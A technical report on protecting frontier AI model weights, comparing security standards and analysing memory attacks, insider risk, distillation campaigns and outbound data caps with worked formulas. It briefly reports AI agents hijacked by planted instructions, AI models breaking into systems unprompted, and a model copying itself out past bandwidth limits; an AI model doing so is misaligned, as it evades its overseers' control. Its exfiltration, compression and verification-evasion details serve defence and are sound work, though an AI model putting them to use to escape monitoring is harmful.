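ETSI, a European standards organisation that began in telecommunications, published EN 304 223, a European standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI models and systems, around the start of 2026. The standard grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025, intending it to become an international standard. ETSI first issued a technical specification based on the code in 2025.

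Like the UK code, the ETSI standard has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. This is much more of a model's life than SP 800-218A covers, since that document stops before deployment. Each principle contains provisions for particular roles. *Developers* create or adapt a model, *system operators* deploy and run it, and *data custodians* control the data. The UK code excludes academics who build systems only for research and never deploy them.

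The provision most relevant to secrecy requires developers to protect weights proportionately where they could be confidential. Other provisions require an inventory of assets, separate environments for development and tuning, and least privilege in those environments. Developers that offer a model through an online interface must guard against attacks through it, for instance by limiting how quickly a customer can send requests. Developers must also publish hashes for model components they share, and dispose of models securely when they retire them.

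These are requirements rather than suggestions, which makes the standard firmer than NIST's AI profile. But "proportionate" is open to interpretation, like the "adequate" security that legislators ask for. A developer might decide that encryption and a yearly access review are proportionate, while an assessor considering a foreign intelligence service would want far more. The standard does not rank attackers by strength, so the developer and assessor need to agree on a security level before the assessment starts.

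ETSI doesn't certify companies, so a developer can declare that it conforms to the standard or hire an assessor to check the provisions. The standard suits a company that uses or adapts AI and wants a complete set of minimum requirements. It is useful to a frontier developer mainly because it covers operation and disposal, but the developer should add stricter requirements for the weights.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 42001

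ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats specific to AI systems, for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. It explains what these threats can lead to and how to detect and reduce them. The threats it covers include model theft, poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. In 2025 it reached the Draft International Standard stage, when national standards bodies vote and comment on the text.

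A company cannot be certified against guidance of this kind, because it recommends measures without requiring them. The company can still use the guidance within an information security management system certified under ISO/IEC 27001. The company would use ISO/IEC 27090 to identify threats to its models, then choose controls and record them as part of the certified system. An auditor could then check whether those controls exist.

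Customers are more likely to ask about ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. It applies to organisations that provide or use AI, and independent bodies can certify that they meet it. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

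Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls on subjects such as assessing the effects of AI on people, managing data, documenting resources and dealing with suppliers. An organisation explains which controls it applies and why it leaves others out. None of the 38 is specifically about keeping weights secret. The accompanying guidance mentions model stealing as one of the security threats to consider when running an AI system, but doesn't prescribe a defence such as dual authorization or a cap on outbound data.

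A developer could therefore earn the certificate with weak protection for its weights, if it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures. The certificate still gives a security lead some leverage, because if the risk assessment lists weight theft, managers have to assign someone to deal with it and review progress. A customer who cares about the weights should ask to see how the assessment covers theft, since the certificate alone won't show this.

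### The European standard for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard to support the EU's AI Act. It concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and is separate from ETSI's EN 304 223.

The Act's security article for high-risk systems names several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The new standard, prEN 18282, has to turn these into requirements that companies can test. Weight theft is an attack on confidentiality, but the article is mainly about keeping a system reliable when someone tries to change its behaviour. The Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models in a separate article, so prEN 18282 is unlikely to settle how well frontier developers must protect those models.

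If the European Commission accepts the final standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. That would give it more force than any other document in this group. A draft has no such effect, and a company that follows it now may have to make changes later.

### Combining them

A developer could reasonably use SP 800-53 for the wording of its controls, write its own overlay in NIST's proposed layout, and check it against EN 304 223 to see whether it has forgotten operation or disposal. It can add an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if customers want one. The drafts are worth reading for ideas, but contracts should not depend on them, because their requirements and even their names may change. In each case, the developer has to bring its own description of the attacker:

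| Document | Scope and audience | Treatment of weights | Named attacker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays (COSIS) | SP 800-53 controls for users and developers of AI | Lists weights as a component; the developers' overlay is the most relevant | None in the January outline; starts from types of attack | No draft overlay by 20 October 2026; voluntary |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Cybersecurity outcomes for any organisation affected by AI | Ties a model's sensitivity to its data | Attackers who use AI, without ranking their strength | Preliminary draft; comments under review in November 2026; voluntary |
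| NIST AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models, for their developers | Makes managing model theft an objective | Left to the developer's assessment | Second draft, January 2025; voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Minimum security through an AI system's life, for developers, operators and data custodians | Requires proportionate protection for confidential weights | None | Published; ETSI issues no certificates |
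| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on AI threats for any organisation that develops or uses AI | Covers model theft as a threat | None; organised by threat | Draft International Standard in 2025; guidance only |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI, for organisations that provide or use it | No specific control; guidance mentions model stealing | None | Published in 2023; certifiable |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act | Likely to fall under attacks on confidentiality | None in the Act's article, which lists types of attack | Draft |

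## Finding what compliant controls leave open

A developer might encrypt its weights in storage and in transit, hold its own keys, review access every week, sign every checkpoint, and require two approvals before weights leave approved servers. It would probably do well in an audit against SP 800-53 or the AICM, but an attacker could still read the weights from a server running the model, recruit someone who works with them, or rebuild much of the model's ability from its answers.

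### Weights in memory

On an ordinary inference server, encryption stops protecting the weights when the model loads. The server decrypts them into the main processor's memory and sends them over an internal link to the GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. The weights stay in GPU memory while the service runs. Anyone who controls the host's operating system, or the hypervisor that divides the machine among customers, may be able to read them without opening an encrypted file. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that serving software lays out weights in large, regular blocks, so an attacker can reconstruct a model from raw bytes alone. The paper cites earlier research that rebuilt a neural network exactly from traffic on the internal link.

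Confidential computing narrows this exposure. On a server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, a developer can use it like this:

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never hold.
2. The GPUs start in confidential mode. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and between one GPU and another.
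3. The processor signs a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and each GPU signs a report on its own state. Both signatures trace back to the manufacturers.
4. The developer's key service checks the signatures and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. If anything differs, the service withholds the decryption key.
5. The confidential machine receives the key, decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and loads them onto the GPUs.

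Steps 3 and 4 are remote attestation, which matters most when another company runs the machines. A cloud engineer who logs in to the host to fix a network card sees only encrypted memory, and a modified copy of the inference software never receives the key.

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. If the approved version has a flaw that exposes its memory, the measurement will still match. The list of approved measurements also becomes as sensitive as the key, because anyone who can add an entry can get their own software approved.

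### What confidential computing costs

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measures the slowdown on Nvidia's H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures it on the newer B200.

| Workload | Chip | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model | H100 | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
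| Running a model, well configured | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Running a model, poorly configured | B200 | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which would benefit from low figures. But they ran each comparison on the same machine and changed only the protection, so the results are fairly convincing.

The slowdown varies widely because the arithmetic runs at full speed and the delay comes from communication. Each instruction the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test, one step of a model needed about 181 instructions. When the processor sent them one at a time, the step took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When the software bundled them, the step took only 4% longer. A developer whose service slows by a third should check its software settings before giving up on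 the protection.

Training costs more because the GPUs exchange far more data. At 10–13%, a three-month run would take roughly 9 to 13 days longer.

Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine whose eight GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. A 2-terabyte model would need two such machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently, so the overhead for the largest models is still uncertain.

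### What the protection leaves out

According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia's confidential mode controls who can read GPU memory but does not encrypt it, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. Asad and Grunseid describe weights in GPU memory as encrypted, but they assumed the security guarantee held without testing it. To be cautious, a security lead should assume that the weights are unencrypted and that someone who can probe the hardware directly might recover them.

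Chipmakers also exclude many physical attacks from what they promise to stop. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack named TEE.fail to show that equipment costing less than $1,000 could recover attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD servers by monitoring the connection to their memory. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass attestation. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator than against a technician who can open the server. A developer that relies on it still needs guards, locked racks and tamper-evident seals.

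The protection also has to cover every machine that handles the weights, since one unprotected server exposes whatever it holds. That is hard when a developer rents several kinds of chip from several cloud providers. Gekker and colleagues note that the industry has no common format for checking attestations from different manufacturers.

Keeping data secret from the cloud provider also makes it harder for the developer to monitor its own system. Nvidia's tools for tracing GPU activity partly shut off in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. Gekker and colleagues list uncertainty about how to investigate an incident inside a confidential machine among the barriers to adoption. The developer should decide which logs may leave the machine before starting the service.

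### Research on stronger protection

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, which scatters and shuffles a model's weights in GPU memory so that captured bytes no longer form a readable model. They describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM needs no special hardware and barely slows the model, but an attacker who takes over the server's operating system, or obtains the map of where each piece is stored, can defeat it.

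Gekker and colleagues propose a more ambitious *secure weight module*, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. In current confidential computing, a flaw in any one of dozens of components can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and accept only a few fixed operations, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the weights cannot leave it.

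Tamper-resistant modules already protect encryption keys, but they contain fairly simple chips. A secure weight module would need to enclose a full AI accelerator and slow it by less than about 10%. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years. The complete module is probably several years away, so a developer with a model due in 18 months can't plan on using it.

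### Insiders and AI agents

Hardware can keep out the people who run the machines, but a developer's own staff have legitimate reasons to use the weights. Researchers test new versions for dangerous abilities and fine-tune them, and engineers debug crashes.

Least privilege reduces the number of people worth bribing, but people whose work requires access can still be bribed. Their access should be indirect, as NIST's AI profile recommends, through an interface that never releases the files. How well this protects the weights depends on what the interface returns. Text answers reveal little about the weights, but a researcher studying how the model works internally needs the intermediate values it computes, which reveal much more. If the service also runs the researcher's own code next to the weights, that code may be able to copy the weights into its results. A developer may therefore need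 several interfaces, with the most revealing ones open to the fewest people.

Multi-party authorization covers the rarer cases in which the files have to move. In a hypothetical example, suppose 40 people can request or approve a transfer, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of turning dishonest in a given year. The chance that at least one turns dishonest is about 18%. If each transfer needs a requester and two approvers, a theft requires three dishonest people, and the chance of at least three is about 0.1%.

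Colleagues are not really independent, though. A foreign agency that recruits one member of a team can use that person to approach the others, and a manager can pressure two subordinates. Careless approvers are probably a bigger problem than corrupt ones. If each approver accepts 30% of requests without reading them, a single dishonest requester gets both approvals 9% of the time. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 61%, so a refused request should trigger an alert. The requester also shouldn't choose the approvers, and NIST suggests rotating who approves requests to make collusion harder.

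An administrator who controls the approval software can avoid all of this by switching off the rule or editing the logs. It helps to split these powers, with one team running storage, a second the approvals and a third the logs, and to require two people for any change to the rules. Attestation adds a check that doesn't depend on those administrators' honesty, because modified software will not receive the key. But somebody has to administer the key service too, so a developer can reduce the number of people with this much power to a handful and watch them closely, but can't eliminate the risk entirely.

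AI agents increasingly do some of the work that staff do. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance. An agent that runs under an engineer's account has all the engineer's access and can take thousands of actions overnight. An attacker may be able to hijack it by planting instructions in a document it reads. An agent may also break into systems without an outsider directing it, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked into Hugging Face.

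Each agent should have its own account, with narrower permissions than the person it works for. It should not count as an approver, even alongside another agent. A trick that fools one agent will probably fool a second one built on the same model, so the two are not as independent as two people usually are. If an agent launches 500 jobs a day, people asked to approve each one will do so carelessly. Human approval works better for changes to what the agent is allowed to do.

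### The limits of private vetting

A developer can also try to avoid hiring people who would steal model weights, but standard commercial background checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment. They won't reveal debts that make someone easy to blackmail, or contacts with a foreign intelligence service. Government clearance investigations include finances, foreign travel and contacts, and substance use, and an applicant who lies may face legal penalties. Private employers don't have the same legal powers or access to the same intelligence.

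False identities weaken commercial checks further. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A records check on a stolen identity returns the real owner's clean record. Meeting new employees in person and verifying their documents would help more here than a longer questionnaire.

Even a thorough investigation describes a person at one moment. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied files from the NSA in 2013. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating checks periodically and whenever someone gains more access, but they warn that very strict personnel rules can slow research and put off talented applicants. Developers should therefore assume that some dishonest people will pass vetting, and use it in addition to technical limits.

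### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that stopped every insider and secured every server could still lose much of a model's value to distillation, which needs only the answers the developer sells. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that even a secure weight module would not prevent this. Distillers especially want a model's reasoning, the step-by-step working it produces before its final answer, so developers often hide or encrypt it.

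OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, soon after the Chinese company released R1. Much more detailed disclosures followed in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google reported that a single campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In April, the White House accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models, ASIS International reports. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had run the largest campaign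 yet against Claude, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026).

OpenAI's case from July is the most instructive about relying on encryption. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the campaign's operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had the model write it out in plain text in another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators did not break the encryption or get into a database. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI encrypted the reasoning would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. It linked a core part of the campaign to Moonshot but published no technical evidence for the link.

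The obvious defence is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests an account can send in a given time. The averages in three of these cases show why that isn't enough:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies against Claude, disclosed February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba-linked accounts against Claude, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 1,150, or 26 a day |
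| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

A programmer can easily send 26 requests in a morning, so a rate limit low enough to stop distillers' accounts would also stop most paying customers. Rate limits still force a distiller to obtain more accounts, but accounts seem easy to replace. Just Security reports that new accounts appeared within hours after Anthropic banned the ones it had found, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once.

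Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic searches for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt, and shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies. It has also tightened verification for educational, research and startup accounts, which distillers often exploited. In their September 2026 advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

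The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. One risk is that an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling gets worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also report that distillers test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

Another approach is to change the interface. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with each new message. Distillers were editing the earlier conversation to get Claude to print the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now checks whether anything before a block has changed, and rejects the request if it has. The check applies to every account using the newest models. It also affects legitimate developers whose products shorten or edit old messages to save space. They have to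 rewrite that software or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Anthropic can't count the distillation it fails to detect, so the true reduction may be smaller. Even a 99% cut to a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges would leave 288,000, nearly twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

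It is less clear how much the distillers gain. NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of Chinese companies' development, not a supplement. But they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, before either was released. Anthropic's interpretation also supports the chip export controls that the company favours. The traffic is well documented, but outsiders can't yet tell how much of a rival's progress came from it. A distiller still needs chips, engineers and a model of its own to train, so distillation gives it less than a copy of the weights would.

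Trade secret law offers limited help against distillation. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers, so they are hard to call secret. It considers the case different when a distiller obtains the model's full hidden reasoning, which is closer to what happened to OpenAI in July. Some of the accused companies are also lawful customers elsewhere. OpenAI and Google sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and would lose legal business if they blocked every account connected to these companies.

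### Missing controls or unused ones

Defenders of the general standards can reply that these gaps are mostly the developer's fault. SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements, and several address the same problems:

| Problem | SP 800-53 control | In a security baseline? | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights in memory | SC-39(1), hardware separation of processes | No | Which hardware to use |
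| One insider copying weights | AC-3(2), dual authorization | No | Which actions need it |
| An administrator deleting logs | AU-9(5), dual authorization for audit records | No | Which records it covers |
| Untrustworthy staff | PS-3, personnel screening | Yes, all three | When to screen again |
| Bulk questioning of a model | AC-23, protection against data mining | No | Which techniques to use, and where |

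On this view, the existing controls are good, and a developer that implements only a baseline and leaves its insiders unchecked has chosen badly among them. Writing a new AI standard would take years and might repeat much of what exists. Gekker and colleagues partly agree. They want AI security to build on established frameworks and add new measures only where AI requires them. They also want measurable requirements instead of instructions to "adequately protect" weights.

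The defenders are right about insiders, because dual authorization is not specific to AI and a developer that applies AC-3(2) and AU-9(5) to the right actions gets most of the available protection. But four of the five controls in the table are not in any security baseline, so every developer has to find them among a thousand others. If many companies omit the same controls, better defaults would do more good than blaming each company. An overlay for AI developers could provide these defaults without adding controls to the catalogue.

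The argument is weaker for weights in memory. A developer can select SC-39(1) and specify every detail, but it can't buy a GPU that withstands every physical attack. Choosing controls better won't fix that, and neither will a new standard until the hardware improves.

Distillation fits the catalogue worst. NIST wrote AC-23 for databases, and its suggestions include limiting how often people can send queries and alerting staff to unusual ones. Both measures can be applied to models, though an assessor might reasonably doubt that a model counts as a data store. Heavy use of a database looks suspicious because a customer usually needs only a few records, but a model's best customers send millions of requests, and each answer is something the developer meant to sell.

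A developer can still write its own useful version of AC-23. It might require an alert when linked accounts send more than 5,000 similar prompts in a day. The July campaign against OpenAI averaged 8,000 a day over its two documented days, so this rule could have caught it. But it would have worked only if OpenAI's tools had linked the 4,000 accounts involved, each of which sent about two prompts a day. Developers have to learn to recognise such links from their own traffic and other companies' reports.

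## Calculating a limit on outbound data

A cap on all data leaving the systems that hold the weights can delay a theft even after the attacker has beaten the access rules and encryption, because the attacker still has to transfer all of a very large file, whole or in pieces. A distiller, by contrast, can avoid limits on individual accounts by opening thousands of them. How long a cap delays the theft of weights depends on the number the developer chooses, and the general standards don't specify one.

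### What the control asks for

SC-7(10), the SP 800-53 control on preventing exfiltration, lets each organisation choose its methods and how often it tests them. NIST's suggested techniques include comparing traffic with its expected volume and type, searching for hidden messages, and closing unneeded external connections, but not a fixed cap on outbound data. A developer could install a data-loss tool, test it once a year and pass an assessment without knowing how long it would take to transfer 2 terabytes out of its network.

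*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft that adapts SP 800-53 for defence against the most capable states. It calls for hardware that caps the flow of data out of weight enclaves, the isolated zones where systems have direct access to weights. An intruder who controls a server can rewrite a software limit on that server, but not a limit built into a separate device. The cap also keeps working when monitoring has failed to detect the attack.

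The draft doesn't give a rate either. Organisations are to base the limit on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". The draft also leaves the frequency of the tests blank.

### The formula

Sending a file of size *S* over a connection with a limit of *B* takes *S* / *B*. Two things change this for a thief. Compression by a factor of *k* shrinks the file to *S* / *k*. And a thief who wants to stay unnoticed can't take over the whole connection, so only a share *f* of it is usable. The time to steal the weights is then

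*T* = *S* / (*k* × *f* × *B*)

Network speeds are in bits and file sizes usually in bytes, so *S* needs multiplying by eight. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits.

| Outbound limit *B* | Compression *k* | Usable share *f* | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 1 | 1 | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 1 | 1 | 185 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 10 | 1 | 18.5 days |
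| 1 megabit per second | 10 | 0.1 | 185 days |

The last two rows differ only in *f*, which is the hardest of the four quantities to know. Setting *f* to 1 assumes that the thief can use the whole connection without anyone noticing. The result is a minimum time that doesn't depend on the monitoring, provided the estimate of *k* is right. A smaller *f* gives a longer minimum time, but it is valid only if the developer would notice a thief who used more of the connection.

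*B* has to be the limit for the whole boundary. If 500 servers may each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all of them can send 2 terabytes in about nine hours.

### When a service sends out more than the model's own size

Suppose a public service produces a trillion tokens a day. A token is a word or piece of a word, and takes about four bytes as text. The service must send out 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the weights, so any cap that lets it run must allow an average of about 370 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief with full use of the connection could steal the weights in 12 hours, or in a little over one hour if they were compressed tenfold.

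For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues state that their cap assumes the weights are substantially larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Where this is false, they say, the developer needs other controls. The assumption usually holds for a training cluster, which mostly sends out progress figures and logs, but it can easily be false for a popular chatbot.

A developer can reduce the amount of data it has to send out. The draft suggests removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, sending totals instead of raw results, and moving data-intensive systems inside the boundary. A service could also send each token as a number, which takes about 17 bits if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and convert the numbers back into text outside. That roughly halves the traffic, but the trillion-token service would need to cut its traffic several hundredfold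 to get down to 1 megabit per second.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) considers an extreme version, in which a developer caps the total data its inference servers may ever upload, so that an attacker in complete control of them still couldn't get the weights out. Even if that proves unworkable, Greenblatt argues, the attacker has to take over a substantial fraction of the upload bandwidth, which may be a serious obstacle. If the cap closely matches normal traffic, the attacker must either accept a small *f* in the formula or cause a visible disturbance.

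### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies that compress models to save memory usually stop at about a quarter of the original size. A thief can compress further, accepting more damage to the answers and repairing it later with some additional training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested how much this helps on two small open models from the Qwen2 family. Its baseline was AQLM, a leading compression method for models that must still run efficiently. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%.

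| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | Score, compressed and retrained | Score, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5) | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5) | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost less than two points at 14-fold compression. (The study reports this as 16-fold, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14.) Random weights given the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file did carry the model's knowledge. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, and at milder levels the new method was no better than AQLM. But the larger model was retrained on only 50 million tokens, against a billion for the smaller one, and a well-funded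 thief could use far more than either.

The study's most alarming figure is 160-fold compression for Llama-3-70B, but it is based only on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. Nobody ran the compressed model to see whether it still worked, so the figure is only a warning about what may be possible for large models. A compression factor of 10 is too optimistic for planning a defense. A cautious developer might use 32, the factor used in the study's theft scenario.

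That scenario concerns a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. The thief controls 200,000 of a service's 100 million daily accounts and can use a tenth of the data they receive. The time to steal the model then depends heavily on what the service sends its users:

| Daily output per user | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
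| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

A text-only service has a large margin even against a thief who compresses the weights well, but adding voice removes that margin. The study therefore suggests keeping the servers that hold a language model's weights apart from those that generate images and sound, so that only text has to cross the inner boundary.

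How much a delay helps the developer depends on the chance of detecting the theft while it is under way. The study assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day, at which the 118-day theft succeeds 89% of the time, so the delay helps little. With a 5% chance each day, the same theft would succeed only 0.2% of the time, but compressing the weights to shorten it to 3.7 days would raise the thief's chance to 83%. The model doesn't account for the fact that a faster theft would probably be easier to notice. It also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the developer's own machines, where someone might spot it.

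Making weights harder to compress has not worked well so far. In the study, training one small model for this purpose made compression only 3–10% less effective, which would extend the time needed to steal the weights from 18.5 days to about 20. A hidden watermark in the weights was more promising and needed less computation, taking a tenth of a second. It recorded when and where a copy was made and survived light retraining, but it was not tested against someone trying to remove it. A watermark may help a developer trace a stolen copy, but it does not slow the theft.

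### Reducing the share a thief can use

A public service that can't lower *B* enough can try to lower *f* instead. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to do this when an attacker controls the inference server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers.

The defence relies on being able to reproduce a model's answers. A model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that the developer can record. With the same weights, prompt and seed, a second computer should produce almost the same answer. Small rounding differences make more than one token possible at only about 2% of positions. A separate, trusted server can recheck a random sample of answers and flag tokens that the model would not have produced. To avoid the flags, a thief has to hide data in the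 choice of tokens at those few positions.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the output without being detected. Theft would therefore take more than 200 times as long as it would from a service that checks nothing. For a 1-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, it would take over 200 days instead of about one.

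These 200 days apply only if the thief can't compress the weights. With the 14-fold compression from the other study, they shrink to about two weeks. The trillion-token service has even less time because it sends out twice its model's size each day. Verification alone raises the time needed to steal its weights from 12 hours to 100 days, but 32-fold compression cuts that to about three days. That may be enough for a security team that reacts within hours, but it is far too short for one that reads its logs once a month.

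False alarms are another difficulty. The paper gives the rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its main text. If the service checked every one of its trillion daily tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10 billion wrong flags a day and the second about 100 million. Checking a sample reduces the number, but the developer still has to group flags by user, machine or period before a person can act on them. Rinberg and colleagues let the developer decide how to group them, since a thief might concentrate the stolen data in one account or spread it over thousands.

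A server can check all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, which uses the chips three to five times as efficiently as writing the answer did. But the method depends on a checking server that the attacker hasn't reached, logs that nobody can alter, and a sample that nobody can predict. It also works only if all data leaves through the answers. An attacker with another way out, such as a forgotten backup link, avoids the check.

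### Outbound limits at Anthropic

Anthropic has used outbound bandwidth controls since May 2025. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* calls them preliminary and describes them as the most specific to model weights of more than 100 security measures. Security systems can also block traffic when its volume looks suspicious. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult even for an attacker who had otherwise broken in.

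To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems. This work had the early benefit of improving its ability to detect and respond to attacks. In its full report on the new protections, Anthropic also described the controls as preparation for moving weights to isolated networks, if that eventually becomes necessary.

The controls were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote in a risk report that they make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Employees watch for jobs that use unusual amounts of outbound bandwidth. Anthropic also relies on the controls against its own models, since a model that tried to copy itself out would face the same limit. Automated tests check that machines that shouldn't be able to exchange traffic can't, so that a careless network change doesn't open a route unnoticed.

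By October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also reported a prototype that runs on production inference and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. An Anthropic employee co-authored the verification study. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signing has so far caught one harmless glitch.

Anthropic describes these controls but doesn't give the rate, the compression it assumes or the time it expects a theft to take. Keeping the rate secret is reasonable, because a thief could use it to plan, but outsiders can't tell whether the limit would delay a theft by an hour or a year. An assessor with access to the company's systems should ask for all three numbers.

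### Setting the limit

A developer can work backwards from the time it needs. Rearranging the formula gives *B* = *S* / (*k* × *f* × *T*). Take a research cluster that holds a 2-terabyte model, with targets invented for the example:

1. Choose *T*. The security team reviews unusual traffic every week and can take another week to investigate, so the developer wants at least 30 days.
2. Choose *S*. This should be the smallest model on the cluster that needs protection, because the same cap protects a small model for less time.
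3. Choose *k* and *f*. The developer assumes 32-fold compression and a thief who can use the whole connection.
4. Calculate *B*. The compressed model is 62.5 gigabytes, so the limit is about 2.1 gigabytes a day, or 190 kilobits per second.
5. Measure what the cluster really sends for several weeks, including logs, backups and administrators' sessions, and compare.

If *S* refers to a version that the developer has already compressed, *k* should be smaller. For example, if a model can be compressed 32-fold from two bytes per parameter, a version stored at one byte per parameter can be compressed only another 16-fold.

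If the researchers need 1.5 gigabytes a day, they can work within the cap. If they need 20, the cap would stop their work, and raising it to 20 would cut the margin to about three days. The developer should first look at what makes up the 20 gigabytes. Researchers may be downloading full records of experiments when they need only the averages, or running an analysis tool outside the cluster that could run inside it.

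The period over which the device counts outbound data matters as much as the rate. A limit of 2.1 gigabytes a day, enforced as a monthly allowance, would let someone send out the whole compressed model in one afternoon. The device should count over minutes or hours and shouldn't let unused allowance build up.

### Testing it and allowing exceptions

The exfiltration tests in SC-7(10) can check whether the system enforces the limit calculated with the formula. A tester places a file of random data inside the boundary, tries to send it out by every available route, and records how much leaves before the device or a person stops it. Random data is better than a real model because a mistake in the test then leaks nothing. The tester should send from many servers at once, to check that the limit applies to their total, and slowly enough to stay under the alert threshold. In the example above,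 the system fails the test if more than 2.1 gigabytes leaves in a day across all routes combined.

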